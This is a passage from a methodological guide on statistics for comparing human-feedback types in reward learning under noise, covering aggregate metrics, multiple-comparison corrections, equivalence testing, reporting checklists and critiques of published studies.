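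Jordan and colleagues were more pessimistic. Their bootstrap intervals became reliable only with 10 to 100 seeds per algorithm and environment, depending on how they weighted the environments. Their test was stricter, since the intervals for all eight algorithms had to be right at once. For a single comparison on one robot with five or ten runs, Welch's interval is the safer choice.

### Interquartile means, profiles and the probability of improvement

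An experiment in several environments also needs a way to combine the scores. Agarwal and colleagues object to the mean because a few very high scores can dominate it, and to the median because it ignores most of the scores and varies too much. On Atari, getting a reasonably narrow interval for the median took 50 to 100 runs per game.

They recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), calculated on the middle half of the runs from all tasks pooled together. If $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(n)}$ are the scores in ascending order and k is n/4 rounded down, then

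$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(j)}$$

For the five ratings runs, k = 1 and the IQM is the average of 0.58, 0.62 and 0.66, which is 0.62. If the worst run had scored 0 instead of 0.50, the mean would fall to 0.52 but the IQM would stay at 0.62.

The IQM's stability can hide the failed runs that noise causes, and pooling runs across environments makes this worse. Suppose demonstrations work well in three environments but noise ruins every run in a fourth. If each environment has the same number of runs, the failed runs are the lowest quarter, and the IQM drops the whole environment. Jordan and colleagues prefer the mean for this reason when an algorithm has to work reliably on every problem. Normalised returns rarely go far above 1, so the very high scores that worried Agarwal and colleagues matter less here. The mean should be the main result, with the IQM as a check.

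A performance profile avoids choosing a summary. It shows the share of runs that score above τ, for every value of τ:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of runs that score above } \tau}{M \times N}$$

where M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs per task. For the ratings runs, the profile is 80% at 0.55, 60% at 0.60 and 20% at 0.70. The area under it is the mean, provided no score is negative. Plotting one profile for clean feedback and one for noisy feedback shows what kind of damage the noise did. If it made every policy slightly worse, the whole curve moves to the left. If it ruined a third of the runs and spared the others, the curve drops by a third even at low scores.

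The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of feedback type X beats a random run of type Y on the same task. To estimate it, one compares every X run with every Y run, counts a tie as half a win, and averages over tasks. For example, if five runs using comparisons score 0.56, 0.60, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.79, and win 16 of their 25 match-ups against five runs using ratings, the estimate is 64%. The difference is significant if a 95% interval for this probability excludes 50%. With this measure, Agarwal and colleagues found that many published improvements were only 50% to 70% likely to beat the older method in a given run.

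The probability of improvement ignores the size of the gap, so a type that is always 1% better scores the same as one that is always twice as good. It also can't replace the interaction, because it can show that ratings usually beat comparisons under noise but not that noise harms ratings less.

### Many comparisons

Six feedback types make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the experimenter tested every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 37%. Repeating these tests at four noise levels in each of six environments gives 360 tests, of which about 18 would be significant by luck alone.

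The best protection is to name one primary contrast before the experiment. This could be the interaction between feedback type (ratings or comparisons) and noise (none or one stated level), averaged over all six environments. It needs no correction because it is a single test. With ten pipelines per cell and the spread of 0.137 from the nested example, the interaction has a standard error of 0.087 in one environment and 0.035 averaged over six. Averaging therefore lowers the smallest interaction detectable with 80% power from 0.24 to 0.10. The experimenter can still use the 360 pairwise tests to find ideas for the next experiment.

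If several tests matter equally, they need a correction for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni method divides the significance level by the number of tests, m, so a level of 0.05 becomes 0.0033 for 15 tests and 0.00014 for 360. Compared with no correction, keeping 80% power takes about 1.8 times as many runs for 15 tests and 2.8 times as many for 360. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and never finds fewer differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

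The results of Li and colleagues on HalfCheetah at an error rate of 40% show how the methods differ. Welch's test gives these p-values for the eight comparisons with random flips:

| Kind of error | p-value | Holm's bar |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.0021 | 0.0063 |
| Distance-hybrid | 0.0025 | 0.0071 |
| Margin | 0.0026 | 0.0083 |
| Magnitude-hybrid | 0.0044 | 0.0100 |
| Magnitude | 0.0096 | 0.0125 |
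| Encoded distance | 0.18 | 0.0167 |
| The other two | Above 0.4 | Not reached |

Four of the eight differences are significant under Bonferroni, which tests every row at 0.0063, and five are significant under Holm. But these eight are among 96 comparisons the study makes on its three main tasks. Correcting for all 96 lowers the Bonferroni level to 0.0005, and none of the eight is significant at that level.

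*Deep Reinforcement Learning* also suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. To do this across m tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and counts the tests with the i smallest p-values as findings. It suits a broad search in which a few false findings are tolerable.

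Bootstrap intervals corrected for multiple comparisons need many resamples. Jordan and colleagues corrected for 112 combinations of algorithm and environment but drew 10,000 resamples, which left only about two beyond each end of an interval.

A hierarchical model takes a different approach and estimates all the environments together. It assumes that the interaction varies between environments around an overall average $\bar\Delta$, with a standard deviation of τ (not the τ of the performance profile). If one environment's own estimate is d, with standard error σ, the model's estimate for that environment is

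$$\hat\Delta = \bar\Delta + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(d - \bar\Delta)$$

Suppose the overall average is 0.10, τ is 0.05 and σ is 0.087. An environment with a measured interaction of 0.30 then gets an estimate of 0.15. The model attributes most of the gap between 0.30 and the average to chance, which reduces false positives without a stricter significance level. Six environments give only a rough estimate of τ, however, so the experimenter should check whether other plausible values change the conclusion.

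The model can also support a claim about new environments, but the interval is wider. In this example, the standard error of the overall average rises from 0.035 to 0.041. It can rise much more when tasks differ greatly, as Agarwal and colleagues found when they resampled Atari games as well as runs.

### An interval for a noise tolerance threshold

A threshold needs its own interval, because it depends on scores at several noise levels. The experimenter resamples the pipelines at every noise level, redraws the degradation curve and records where it crosses the bar. After 10,000 repetitions, the percentiles of the crossing points give the interval. If the bar is a share of the noiseless score, the experimenter has to recalculate it in every resample.

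With a bar of 0.5, 20 pipelines per noise level and a spread of 0.137, the invented type A has a threshold of 0.67, with a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.74. Type B has a threshold of 0.61, with an interval of about 0.41 to 0.73. B's interval is twice as wide because its curve is flatter, and the uncertainty in a threshold is roughly the uncertainty in the score divided by the slope of the curve. Noise tolerance flattens the curve, so the more tolerant a feedback type is, the harder its threshold is to measure. The difference between the two thresholds is 0.06, with an interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.3, so the data don't show which is higher.

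Some resampled curves never fall below the bar. The experimenter should keep these and record their thresholds as "above the highest noise level tested". Runs that never reach a threshold on a learning curve are handled the same way. If more than 2.5% of the resampled curves never fall below the bar, the interval has no upper limit. A curve that starts below the bar has a threshold of zero.

### Testing for equivalence

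Colas and colleagues warn against treating a non-significant result as evidence of equality. Agarwal and colleagues give an example from Atari, where one algorithm's lead over another was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more.

To show equivalence, the experimenter must choose a margin in advance, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter in practice. The two feedback types count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of that range.

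Li and colleagues describe magnitude errors on HalfCheetah as similar to random flips at low error rates. At a 10% error rate, the average returns are 642 and 652, and the 90% interval for the difference is −79 to 99. With an equivalence margin of 50 points, the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

If the true difference is zero, the number of runs per type for 80% power is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.64+1.28)^2\,s^2}{m^2}$$

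where m is now the margin. For a margin of 50 points in this example, that is about 39 runs instead of five. Equivalence of an interaction takes twice as many runs per cell. To show that noise costs ratings and comparisons the same normalised return to within 0.05, with a spread of 0.137, an experimenter would need about 260 full pipelines in each of the four cells.

A buyer may need to know only that the cheaper type is not much worse than the other. A one-sided test shows this if the lower end of the 90% interval for the cheaper type's advantage is above −m, where m is the margin. With the same margin and spread, this test needs about three-quarters as many runs as an equivalence test.

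## What a report should contain

A reader can check a claim about noise tolerance only if the report includes the numbers behind it. Machine learning conferences already require authors to disclose some of these numbers, though the requirements were not designed for comparisons of feedback types.

### What existing standards ask for

The NeurIPS conference (2026) requires a completed checklist of 16 questions with every paper, and rejects papers that lack one without reviewing them. Authors answer each question yes, no or not applicable, and justify the answer in a sentence or two. The justification was optional in an earlier version of the checklist.

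Several of the questions apply to experiments on feedback. Authors have to say how far their results are likely to generalise and how they chose their hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. If they show error bars, they have to state which sources of variation the bars cover, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. They should also disclose whether failed or preliminary experiments used extra computing time, but they need not report the results of those experiments. If people took part, authors supply the full instructions given to participants and state how much they were paid.

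The *Reproducibility Checklist* from NAACL, a language processing conference, is more specific about tuning. It calls for the range of values for each hyperparameter, the exact number of training runs, and the criterion for selecting the final values.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends comparing two algorithms in two stages. The experimenter first tries several settings for each algorithm, with multiple runs per setting, and widens the range if the best value lies at its edge. The experimenter then compares the algorithms using the chosen settings. The paper also recommends tolerance intervals for showing how much single runs vary. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains, say, 90% of all runs, so it doesn't shrink to zero as runs accumulate. It suits someone who will train only one robot and wants to know how badly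 the training could go.

### What they leave out

An experimenter comparing feedback types corrupts the data on purpose, and has to do it differently for each type. An author could answer yes to every relevant question on the NeurIPS checklist without saying how many answers were wrong for each type, or which ones. The checklist doesn't specifically require equal human time or equal tuning for the two types. Separate error bars on the four averages would also satisfy it, although the claim depends on the interaction between feedback type and noise.

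Documentation of the feedback itself has a similar gap. NeurIPS asks authors to describe new datasets with a structured template, and its 2026 handbook lists *Datasheets for Datasets* as further reading. In one sentence about future work, Metz and colleagues write that they "may develop" common reporting standards for feedback datasets, including the distribution of the samples, the distribution of the ratings, and the underlying assumptions. It would be useful to report all three.

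The distribution of the samples shows how many pairs are close, which determines how many answers a given amount of noise flips. The distribution of the ratings shows how much of the scale the teacher uses. If 80% of clips are split evenly between two of ten grades and the rest evenly among the other eight, a rating carries at most 2.1 bits instead of 3.3.

Assumptions can favour one type of feedback without anyone noticing. Metz and colleagues leave out pairs of clips whose returns differ by less than 10% of the standard deviation. If returns follow a normal distribution, this removes about 6% of randomly chosen pairs, the ones noise would flip most often. The clips in those pairs can still be rated, so leaving the pairs out makes the comparisons slightly easier but not the ratings.

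A feedback dataset should also come with the teacher's code, the error-free answers, and the time people need for each answer. Anyone can then compare the dataset's answers with the error-free ones to count the errors and see where they fall. The handbook encourages authors to store datasets in a long-term repository with a persistent identifier, which would suit these files too.

### The list, filled in for an invented study

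The table lists nine items in the order a reader needs them. The invented study uses a simulated teacher to compare two types of feedback, ratings and comparisons, on HalfCheetah. It has four cells, one for each combination of feedback type and noise level.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and measure | Comparisons lose more final normalised return to noise than ratings do; written down before the main runs |
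| Noise scale and realised error | Gaussian error in each clip's return, with s = 0.2 of the range; ratings off by 1.8 points (root mean square), 19% of comparisons wrong |
| Error pattern | Mostly near-ties: 36% wrong at a gap of 0.1 of the range, 4% at a gap of 0.5 |
| Feedback budget | 80 human minutes per dataset at both noise levels: 600 ratings at 8 seconds or 1,200 comparisons at 4 seconds |
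| Tuning | 8 reward-model settings in each cell, 3 pilot datasets per setting, chosen by loss on held-out feedback; same policy settings throughout, with predicted rewards standardised |
| Repeats | 40 sets of clips; new errors, reward model and policy for each set in every cell; 160 policies |
| Scores | Ratings 0.78 without noise, 0.72 with; comparisons 0.80 and 0.62; all 160 scores in a public file |
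| Interval | Interaction 0.12, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.20, from 40 paired differences |
| Failed and excluded runs | 3 noisy comparison runs scored about 0.05 and count in full; 2 runs crashed and restarted with the same seeds; none excluded |

If a report omits the claim and its measure, readers can't tell whether the authors chose them after seeing the results. In this study, comparisons score slightly higher without noise and ratings score higher with it, so the authors could have written a headline favouring either.

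Readers can use the realised error to catch mistakes that don't show up in the noise setting. If a bug made the code disturb the returns twice before each comparison, the setting would still be 0.2, but the true s would be 0.28 and about 24% of comparisons would be wrong. Comparisons would then look less tolerant of noise than they are, because they had received more of it than intended. A reader who knows the intended noise and the distribution of returns can calculate that the error rate should be 19%, and so notice the problem.

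Random flips could also produce 19% errors, so without the breakdown by gap, someone might apply the result to raters who often misclick, a case the study didn't test.

If a report leaves out the budget, readers may not notice that one type of feedback received more human time than the other. If the study had used 600 answers of each type, comparisons would have received half as much human time as ratings, and that shortage could have caused some of their loss. Readers may also not notice if researchers collected extra answers at the higher noise level, which would make the loss look too small.

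A report should state what changed between repeats, because the number of repeats means little without that information. Training forty policies on one dataset would produce an interval that looks similar to one from forty policies trained on different datasets, but it would leave out the variation between datasets.

The full set of scores shows when an average hides a split between good and bad runs. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a standard learning algorithm, on a task where a car has to climb a hill. The average return was about −425, but most runs scored around −450 and some around −250. In the invented study, the average of 0.62 for noisy comparisons combines 37 runs that average 0.67 with three that learned almost nothing. Readers can also use the scores to calculate whichever measure suits their own decision.

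The report should state the maximum episode length alongside the scores. On the same hill-climbing task, Patterson and colleagues found that cutting episodes off after 200 steps instead of 10,000 made another algorithm look better and much more consistent, because it limited how low a stuck car could score.

A report on a paired study like this one should give the interval on the interaction. Readers can't calculate it from the averages and standard deviations, because these don't show how the scores correlate.

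Excluding failed runs can remove part of the effect. Without the three failures, the average for noisy comparisons would rise from 0.62 to 0.67, and the interaction would fall from 0.12 to about 0.07. In a few of their DQN runs on a cliff-walking task, the agent learned to jump off the cliff every time, and Patterson and colleagues regard such failures as a property of the algorithm that a report should show. They note that scientists who test rats in mazes often exclude the worst performers, partly because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no such justification.

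### Tuning each feedback type fairly

Researchers have more experience with comparisons than with most other types of feedback, so they may start with good settings for comparisons and poor ones for ratings. If so, the difference in performance partly reflects how well they tuned the settings for each type.

Using the same training settings for every feedback type can favour one type over another. Metz and colleagues trained their policies with the settings they had used to train the experts on the true reward, which gives an advantage to any type whose predicted rewards have a similar scale to the true ones. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for each type, over an equally wide range, and to report the number and the range.

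Trying more settings for one type of feedback than for the other can make it look better even when the two are equally good. Suppose the experimenter tries 16 settings for ratings and four for comparisons, all 20 are equally good, and each gets three runs with a spread of 0.137. On average, the best of the 16 results will be 0.14 too high and the best of the four will be 0.08 too high. If these tuning runs also serve as the final result, ratings will appear to lead by 0.06. New runs with the chosen settings remove this bias, but when some settings are better than others, the longer search can still bring a real advantage.

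The noise level used for tuning also affects the result. A reward model that trains for a long time may do well on clean comparisons but memorise the mistakes when 19% of the labels are wrong. Tuning only on clean feedback therefore measures how well the learner copes with unexpected noise, while retuning at each noise level measures how well it can do once adapted to that noise. Both approaches are reasonable, but they can favour different types of feedback, so the report has to say which one the study used.

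Researchers should choose settings using a measure that is available outside the simulation, which rules out true return. Loss on held-out feedback from the same cell (one feedback type at one noise level) is a practical substitute, because it only has to rank settings within that cell.

### How strongly to word the result

In the abstract, where most readers will find the claim, the authors can say only as much as the evidence supports. The examples below assume that noise harmed comparisons more than the other type of feedback at each stage.

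| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One environment, three seeds per cell | "In our three runs per condition on HalfCheetah, comparisons lost more return to noise on average than ratings did." |
| One environment, 40 pipelines per cell | "On HalfCheetah, with this simulated noise, we estimate that comparisons lose 0.04 to 0.20 more normalised return than ratings." |
| Six environments, with an interval on the average interaction that excludes zero | "Averaged over these six tasks, comparisons lose more return to this simulated noise than ratings do." |
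| People giving both types on tasks with a known reward, with an interval that excludes zero | "The mistakes these people made cost more return with comparisons than with ratings." |

A report based on three seeds should use the past tense and describe only the runs that took place. Patterson and colleagues would call such an experiment a demonstration rather than a scientific study that tests a hypothesis. Even three successes in three runs are weak evidence that training is reliable, because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, about 5% of runs failed badly, so ten runs had a 60% chance of including none of these failures.

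A report on six environments should also show the interaction in each one, because the average could be positive even if ratings lose more from noise in two of them. A claim about robot tasks in general needs a wider interval that allows for differences between tasks, and it needs test tasks that represent the ones it covers.

A test with people needs an error-free reference, which the experimenter can get by having a simulated teacher answer the same questions correctly from the known reward. Without it, the experimenter can tell which type of feedback led to better policies, but not how much of the difference came from mistakes. The report should also avoid claiming much beyond the people and interface tested.

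None of this evidence supports the unqualified sentence "ratings are more robust to noise than comparisons."

### The objection about computing costs

Strict requirements could shut out groups that can't afford many runs. Jordan and colleagues note that highly cited papers often use one, three or five seeds. They estimate that using enough seeds for reliable intervals in their benchmark would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation, which many groups could not pay for. NeurIPS allows for this by accepting "no" as an answer to its question about error bars if the authors explain that the computation would cost too much.

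But most items on the list require disclosure rather than computation, so a group with three runs can still count the wrong labels, describe its tuning, and publish all its scores. Verma worked with one or a few graphics processors and labeled every number with the strength of its evidence and a pointer to the record of the run. Others can also add runs later to a small study reported this way.

A narrow question also takes less compute. The estimate from Jordan and colleagues comes from ranking eight algorithms over many environments, whereas the invented study tests one interaction on one robot. Its 160 policies and 256 reward models, including those for tuning, would take about 300 hours at the speeds Metz and colleagues report, if run one at a time. Metz and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their experiments, which cover six feedback types in ten environments, would take 500 hours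 on one machine. A group with 500 hours could therefore get a convincing answer about two types if it dropped most of the others.

When a group can't do even 40 runs, Jordan and colleagues recommend choosing a question that can be answered with fewer. If only one run is possible, they suggest saving the algorithm's state partway through training, changing one component, training briefly, and then returning to the saved state. A group could use this method to continue training the same half-trained policy with reward models from clean and noisy feedback of each type. This would measure the short-term effect of noise on that policy, not the outcome of a full training run.

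These replies don't remove the disadvantage. A group with little computing power can publish an honest result, but often only a weaker one, and reviewers may prefer a bolder claim. NeurIPS has a category for negative results but says it expects the bar to be high, so a careful study with an inconclusive interval could still be hard to publish.

Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, raises the more basic objection that nobody has explained why, or whether, such statistical rules improve machine learning papers. He has a point about some of the details, which make little difference. With ten runs, using the normal multiplier of 1.96 instead of the correct 2.26 lowers the coverage of a 95% interval only to about 92%. Repeating only the policy can lower coverage much further, as it did in the earlier example, to 37%. Reviewers who have time to check only one thing about an interval should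 check what the experimenter repeated.

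## Judging published comparisons of feedback types

Metz and colleagues point out that few experiments compare feedback types directly. Their own study does, and it also varies the noise, so it comes closest to the experiment with the running robot. Other researchers compare types by how much information an answer contains, which rewards it rules out, or how well people agree. Those results are also relevant to noisy feedback, but often less so than they first appear.

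### Six simulated types under noise

Metz and colleagues write that descriptions seem to be the type of feedback most robust to noise, because noise heavily affected them in only one of six environments. They go further in their discussion, reporting noise-robust results across environments.

The study used ten environments, made up of six simulated robots that walk, run or swim, one robot arm and three driving tasks. The clips came from policies saved at 20 stages of training, so the behaviour ranges from clumsy to skilled. Each dataset held 10,000 clips or, for descriptions, 10,000 clusters of similar states and actions. The sixth feedback type, the descriptive preference, is a comparison between two clusters.

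In one published comparison, the results without noise are averages over five datasets and seeds. The results with noise use three seeds per noise level and include returns only for the six simulated robots. The claim about noise therefore rests on fewer runs and fewer environments than the rest of the study.

As noise increased, the correlation with the true reward held up best for descriptions and fell more for ratings and comparisons. But correlation barely predicted return in this study, so the returns matter more. There, policies often did well even when the reward model had become much less accurate. Swimmer was the most sensitive environment, while Hopper and HalfCheetah seemed less sensitive. (A sentence in the main text calls feedback on HalfCheetah "more susceptible", which seems to contradict this, though it may be missing a word.)

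Noise sometimes even raised the return, including for descriptions, where Metz and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, in which the noise stops the reward model from fitting its data too closely. Their other explanation, that noise mostly affects near-ties, can't apply here because descriptions don't involve pairs.

### What a description contains

A person would not say the descriptions used in this study. The study grouped up to 500,000 state-action pairs into 10,000 clusters and labeled each cluster with the average true reward of its pairs, about 50 per cluster.

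A rating covers up to 50 consecutive steps of one clip. The program adds up their rewards and rounds the total to one of ten grades, and the reward model must infer which steps earned the grade. A description gives the model the unrounded reward at a single point. Descriptions may therefore tolerate noise better because they label a point rather than a clip, regardless of the form the answer takes.

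Four of the six types could be used to check this:

| | Answer is a number | Answer is a choice |
|---|---|---|
| About whole clips | Rating | Comparison |
| About clusters of single steps | Description | Descriptive preference |

If the advantage comes from labelling clusters, both types in the bottom row should lose less to noise than the types above them. If it comes from the form of the answer, the two columns should differ. Without noise, the bottom row generally gave the best returns, which suggests the clusters matter. Metz and colleagues don't make this comparison for noisy feedback.

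Another hint comes from a preliminary experiment on HalfCheetah, in which the reward models for all feedback types learned from single steps, again without noise. When the team averaged the predictions of several networks, policies trained with comparisons or descriptions performed as well as one trained on the true reward. Averaging did not improve the results for ratings, so labelling single steps can't be the whole explanation. The results are averaged over only four runs.

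The noise scale also differs. For ratings and comparisons, the noise is a share of the range of clip returns, while for descriptions it is a share of the range of cluster rewards. If clip returns are evenly spread, their standard deviation is 29% of their range. For cluster rewards it might be only 10%, if most clusters have similar rewards and a few are extreme. The same noise setting would then be almost three times as harsh for descriptions, relative to the differences that the model has to learn, and a fairer test would strengthen the claim that descriptions tolerate noise better. A fairer test would weaken that claim if the clusters are spread more evenly than the clips.

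### What three runs can detect

For each simulated robot, Metz and colleagues list the returns of five experts trained on the true reward with different seeds, which helps readers judge how large chance differences are. On HalfCheetah, the returns average 5,186 with a standard deviation of 238, or 5% of the average. On Walker2d, they average 4,353 with a standard deviation of 1,104, or 25%.

With three runs per type, the difference between types has to be about 2.3 standard deviations by the seed formula, or three for a t-test. That is 10% to 14% of the average expert's return on HalfCheetah and 58% to 76% on Walker2d. New datasets and reward models add variation that the experts' scores don't include, so the differences needed are probably larger.

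The claim that descriptions lose less to noise is about an interaction between feedback type and noise. With five noiseless and three noisy runs for each type, an interaction has to be about 2.9 standard deviations to be detected reliably, even by the more optimistic formula. Averaging over the six environments would lower this to about 1.2 if the spread were similar in all of them. Metz and colleagues don't report this average or an interval for it.

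Picking the most robust of six types after seeing the results also exaggerates its lead. If noise lowered the return of all six by the same amount, the one that seemed to lose least in a single environment would still look about 0.9 standard deviations better than average, or about 1,000 points on Walker2d.

The shaded bands aren't enough to show which feedback type tolerates noise better. The captions define the shading as the range from the worst run to the best for the noiseless curves, but don't define it for the noisy ones. The range of five runs contains the true median 94% of the time, but the range of three contains it only 75%.

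The study does make a good case against assuming that comparisons are the best type of feedback. Without noise, other types matched or beat them across varied tasks, with a new dataset for each seed. Demonstrations did best on Swimmer, for example, and descriptions did well on most tasks. The noise results are a reason to test descriptions further. Because the code is public, another group could add seeds and compare clips with clusters.

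### Comparisons and demonstrations at the same rationality

Ghosal and colleagues ask which type of feedback teaches a learner most from a single answer. Their simulated robot moves around a 10 × 10 grid of tiles in four colours, and the unknown reward assigns a value to each colour. They allow only 1,000 possible rewards, so the learner can calculate the exact probability of each one after every answer.

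Before asking anything, the learner calculates how informative each query is likely to be. For a query x, an answer y and a possible reward θ, the expected information gain is

$$I(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(y \mid x,\theta)}\left[\log \frac{P(y \mid x,\theta)}{P(y \mid x)}\right]$$

An answer is informative when it is much more likely under one possible reward than under the others. The researchers compared the best query of each type, using the same rationality coefficient β for all types. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons at high β and less informative at low β.

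A simplified version of their explanation shows why. Suppose there are eight possible rewards, in four pairs of opposites, and 100 routes. Each reward has its own best route, which is worth 1 if that reward is the true one, −1 if its opposite is, and 0 otherwise. The other 92 routes are worth 0 under every reward, so choosing one reveals nothing about which reward is true.

| β | Information in a demonstration | Information in the best comparison |
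|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 3 | 0.36 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 5 | 1.67 bits | 0.47 bits |

At β = 5, the demonstrator picks the best route 60% of the time, and that route identifies one reward out of eight. At β = 1, the demonstrator picks one of the 92 uninformative routes 91% of the time, but a comparison can leave those routes out. When β falls from 5 to 1, a demonstration loses 99% of its information and a comparison loses 75%. This interaction favours comparisons, and no change of scale can remove it.

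The result depends on how many uninformative options a demonstrator has. Without the 92 extra routes, a demonstration would carry 0.19 bits at β = 1, more than the best comparison. The result also depends on the learner choosing informative comparisons. If the learner picked two of the 100 routes at random, the comparison would carry 0.006 bits on average at β = 1, less than a demonstration. The finding therefore can't be carried over to a fixed dataset of randomly paired clips, like the one Metz and colleagues used.

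Using the same β for both types of feedback assumes that people weigh up rewards equally well when they steer a robot and when they choose between two finished runs. Researchers would have to measure people's β on both tasks to know whether the values are similar.

### What the user study compared

Ghosal and colleagues collected both demonstrations and comparisons from people, but their design can't show which type tolerates noise better. The seven participants gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons. During a demonstration, the robot moved six times per second and kept sliding if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour. The difference in quality between the two types therefore includes the effects of time pressure, practice and help with counting steps.

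In one study, a fitted β worked better than the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not clearly better for comparisons (p = 0.34). Without a test of the interaction between fitting and feedback type, these results don't show that fitting β helps demonstrations more than comparisons.

The paper calculates standard errors over 35 trials, five from each of seven people. If results from the same person correlate at 0.3, the true standard error is about 1.5 times as large. The paper also reports p = 0.0001 for the case where the learner chose between both feedback types, but a two-sided exact test on seven paired differences, one per person, can't give a p-value below 0.016.

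The study does show that equal coefficients are a poor default for these two interfaces, because people did much better with comparisons than with the slippery controls.

### A proof about error-free feedback

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons leave less uncertainty about the reward than demonstrations, corrections or stops. The proof assumes unlimited, error-free feedback and a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of a route's features, such as the number of gold tiles.

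Write Φ for the features of a route and w for the weights. Every answer then becomes an inequality:

$$w^\top\left(\Phi(\text{better}) - \Phi(\text{worse})\right) \ge 0$$

Each inequality rules out the weights that would rank the two routes in the opposite order. The researchers measure ambiguity by the volume of the remaining weights.

A demonstration implies that the chosen route is at least as good as every other route from the same starting point. Comparisons can produce all of these inequalities too, so a complete set of comparisons rules out everything that demonstrations rule out. Comparisons can also rank two inferior routes, which demonstrations may leave unranked.

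Suppose a gold tile is worth 3 and a silver tile is worth 1. Route A crosses two gold and two silver tiles, route B crosses one gold tile, and route C crosses one silver tile. A demonstration of A shows that A beats B and C, which leaves 40% of the possible directions for w. Comparing B with C as well reduces this to 20%.

The argument for corrections is similar, because a correction only compares routes with the same starting point. A stop only compares a route with a halted version of itself. To conclude that comparisons leave less ambiguity than the other feedback type, rather than just no more, Larian and colleagues assume that comparisons provide at least one ordering that the other type doesn't already imply. This is reasonable in most environments, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

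When feedback contains errors, a small volume doesn't imply a good reward model. If someone mistakenly says that C beats B, the inequality rules out the true reward. If they also say that B beats C, only rewards that value gold and silver equally remain. These have zero volume, so the measured ambiguity is as low as possible even though the true reward has been excluded. Even with a 5% error rate, the true reward remains after 20 comparisons only 36% of the time.

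A learner could allow for errors, for example by asking each question many times and taking the majority answer. With unlimited answers, that would remove random flips at any error rate below 50%, but it wouldn't remove consistent errors. With only random flips, the theorem would then hold at all of those error rates, so it still couldn't show which type of feedback gets worse faster as noise increases.

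The order of the types changes when feedback is limited. Larian and colleagues drew between one and 20 error-free answers of each type in a small grid world, 100 times per setting. Demonstrations left the smallest volume at every budget. According to the appendix, comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but in these results comparisons only come close, at around 15 to 20 answers. The budget also counts a whole demonstration as one answer, the same as a choice between two routes.

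This fits the finding of Ghosal and colleagues that demonstrations are more informative per answer when people are highly rational. The theorem requires unlimited answers, while their result at low β concerns one well-chosen answer, so the two together don't show that comparisons are better both with and without noise.

In the title of Larian and colleagues' paper, "robust" means robust to new environments. They learned rewards on some layouts and tested them on others, repeating the full pipeline for each of ten seeds. They leave noisy human feedback to future work.

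### Ratings and choices by people

Studies that collect human answers don't have to invent realistic errors, but they usually have no true reward to check the answers against. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to rate individual language model responses from 1 to 7, and to choose the better of two responses or call them equal. They then turned the ratings into choices and compared these with the choices people had made directly.

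The two methods disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval is 54% to 62%. This disagreement rate looks close to guessing, since two people picking at random from three answers would disagree 67% of the time.

But the 58% measures disagreement, not error. It includes pairs where someone gave two responses the same rating and then preferred one, although neither answer need be wrong. About 80% of human ratings were 5, 6 or 7, so at least 22% of pairs would tie if the ratings were independent. The responses in pairs with inconsistent answers also seemed closer in quality. Bansal and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to denser responses but preferred accuracy when they compared two. This difference between the tasks is systematic, so collecting more answers won't remove it.

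They also compared a fourth annotator with the combined answers of three others. Ratings differed by 1.08 points on average, and choices agreed 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called the pair equal. These numbers are on different scales, so they don't show which type of feedback is noisier.

In this study, a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rather than people supplied the feedback used to train the reward models. It gave 24,600 ratings for $150 and 46,500 choices for $600. A reward model trained on each type then picked the best of several responses. When people chose between responses, the system trained on choices beat the original language model by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings beat it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the system trained on choices led by 4 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.

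So the winner depended on how people judged the results. The choices also cost four times as much and provided more labels, although the researchers removed the ties before training. A fair test of noise tolerance would have to equalise the budget, vary the number of human errors and use a measure of success that favours neither type of feedback.

### Agreement between people

Another kind of human evidence is how much people's answers vary. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) compared two ways of judging a robot's demonstration. People either gave a score for its quality or estimated how much of the task the robot had completed. The table shows the average standard deviation between participants for the four kinds of imperfect demonstration:

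| Demonstration | Progress | Score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect | 16.1 | 22.5 | 0.018 |
| Unaware | 16.8 | 21.1 | 0.060 |
| Corrected | 16.1 | 20.3 | 0.058 |
| Failure | 15.6 | 28.3 | below 0.001 |

People agreed more about progress in all four cases, but only the difference for failed demonstrations is significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a difference than no difference, support the same conclusion. They are about 1.4 for the two middle rows, which is very weak evidence, and over 1,000 for the last row.

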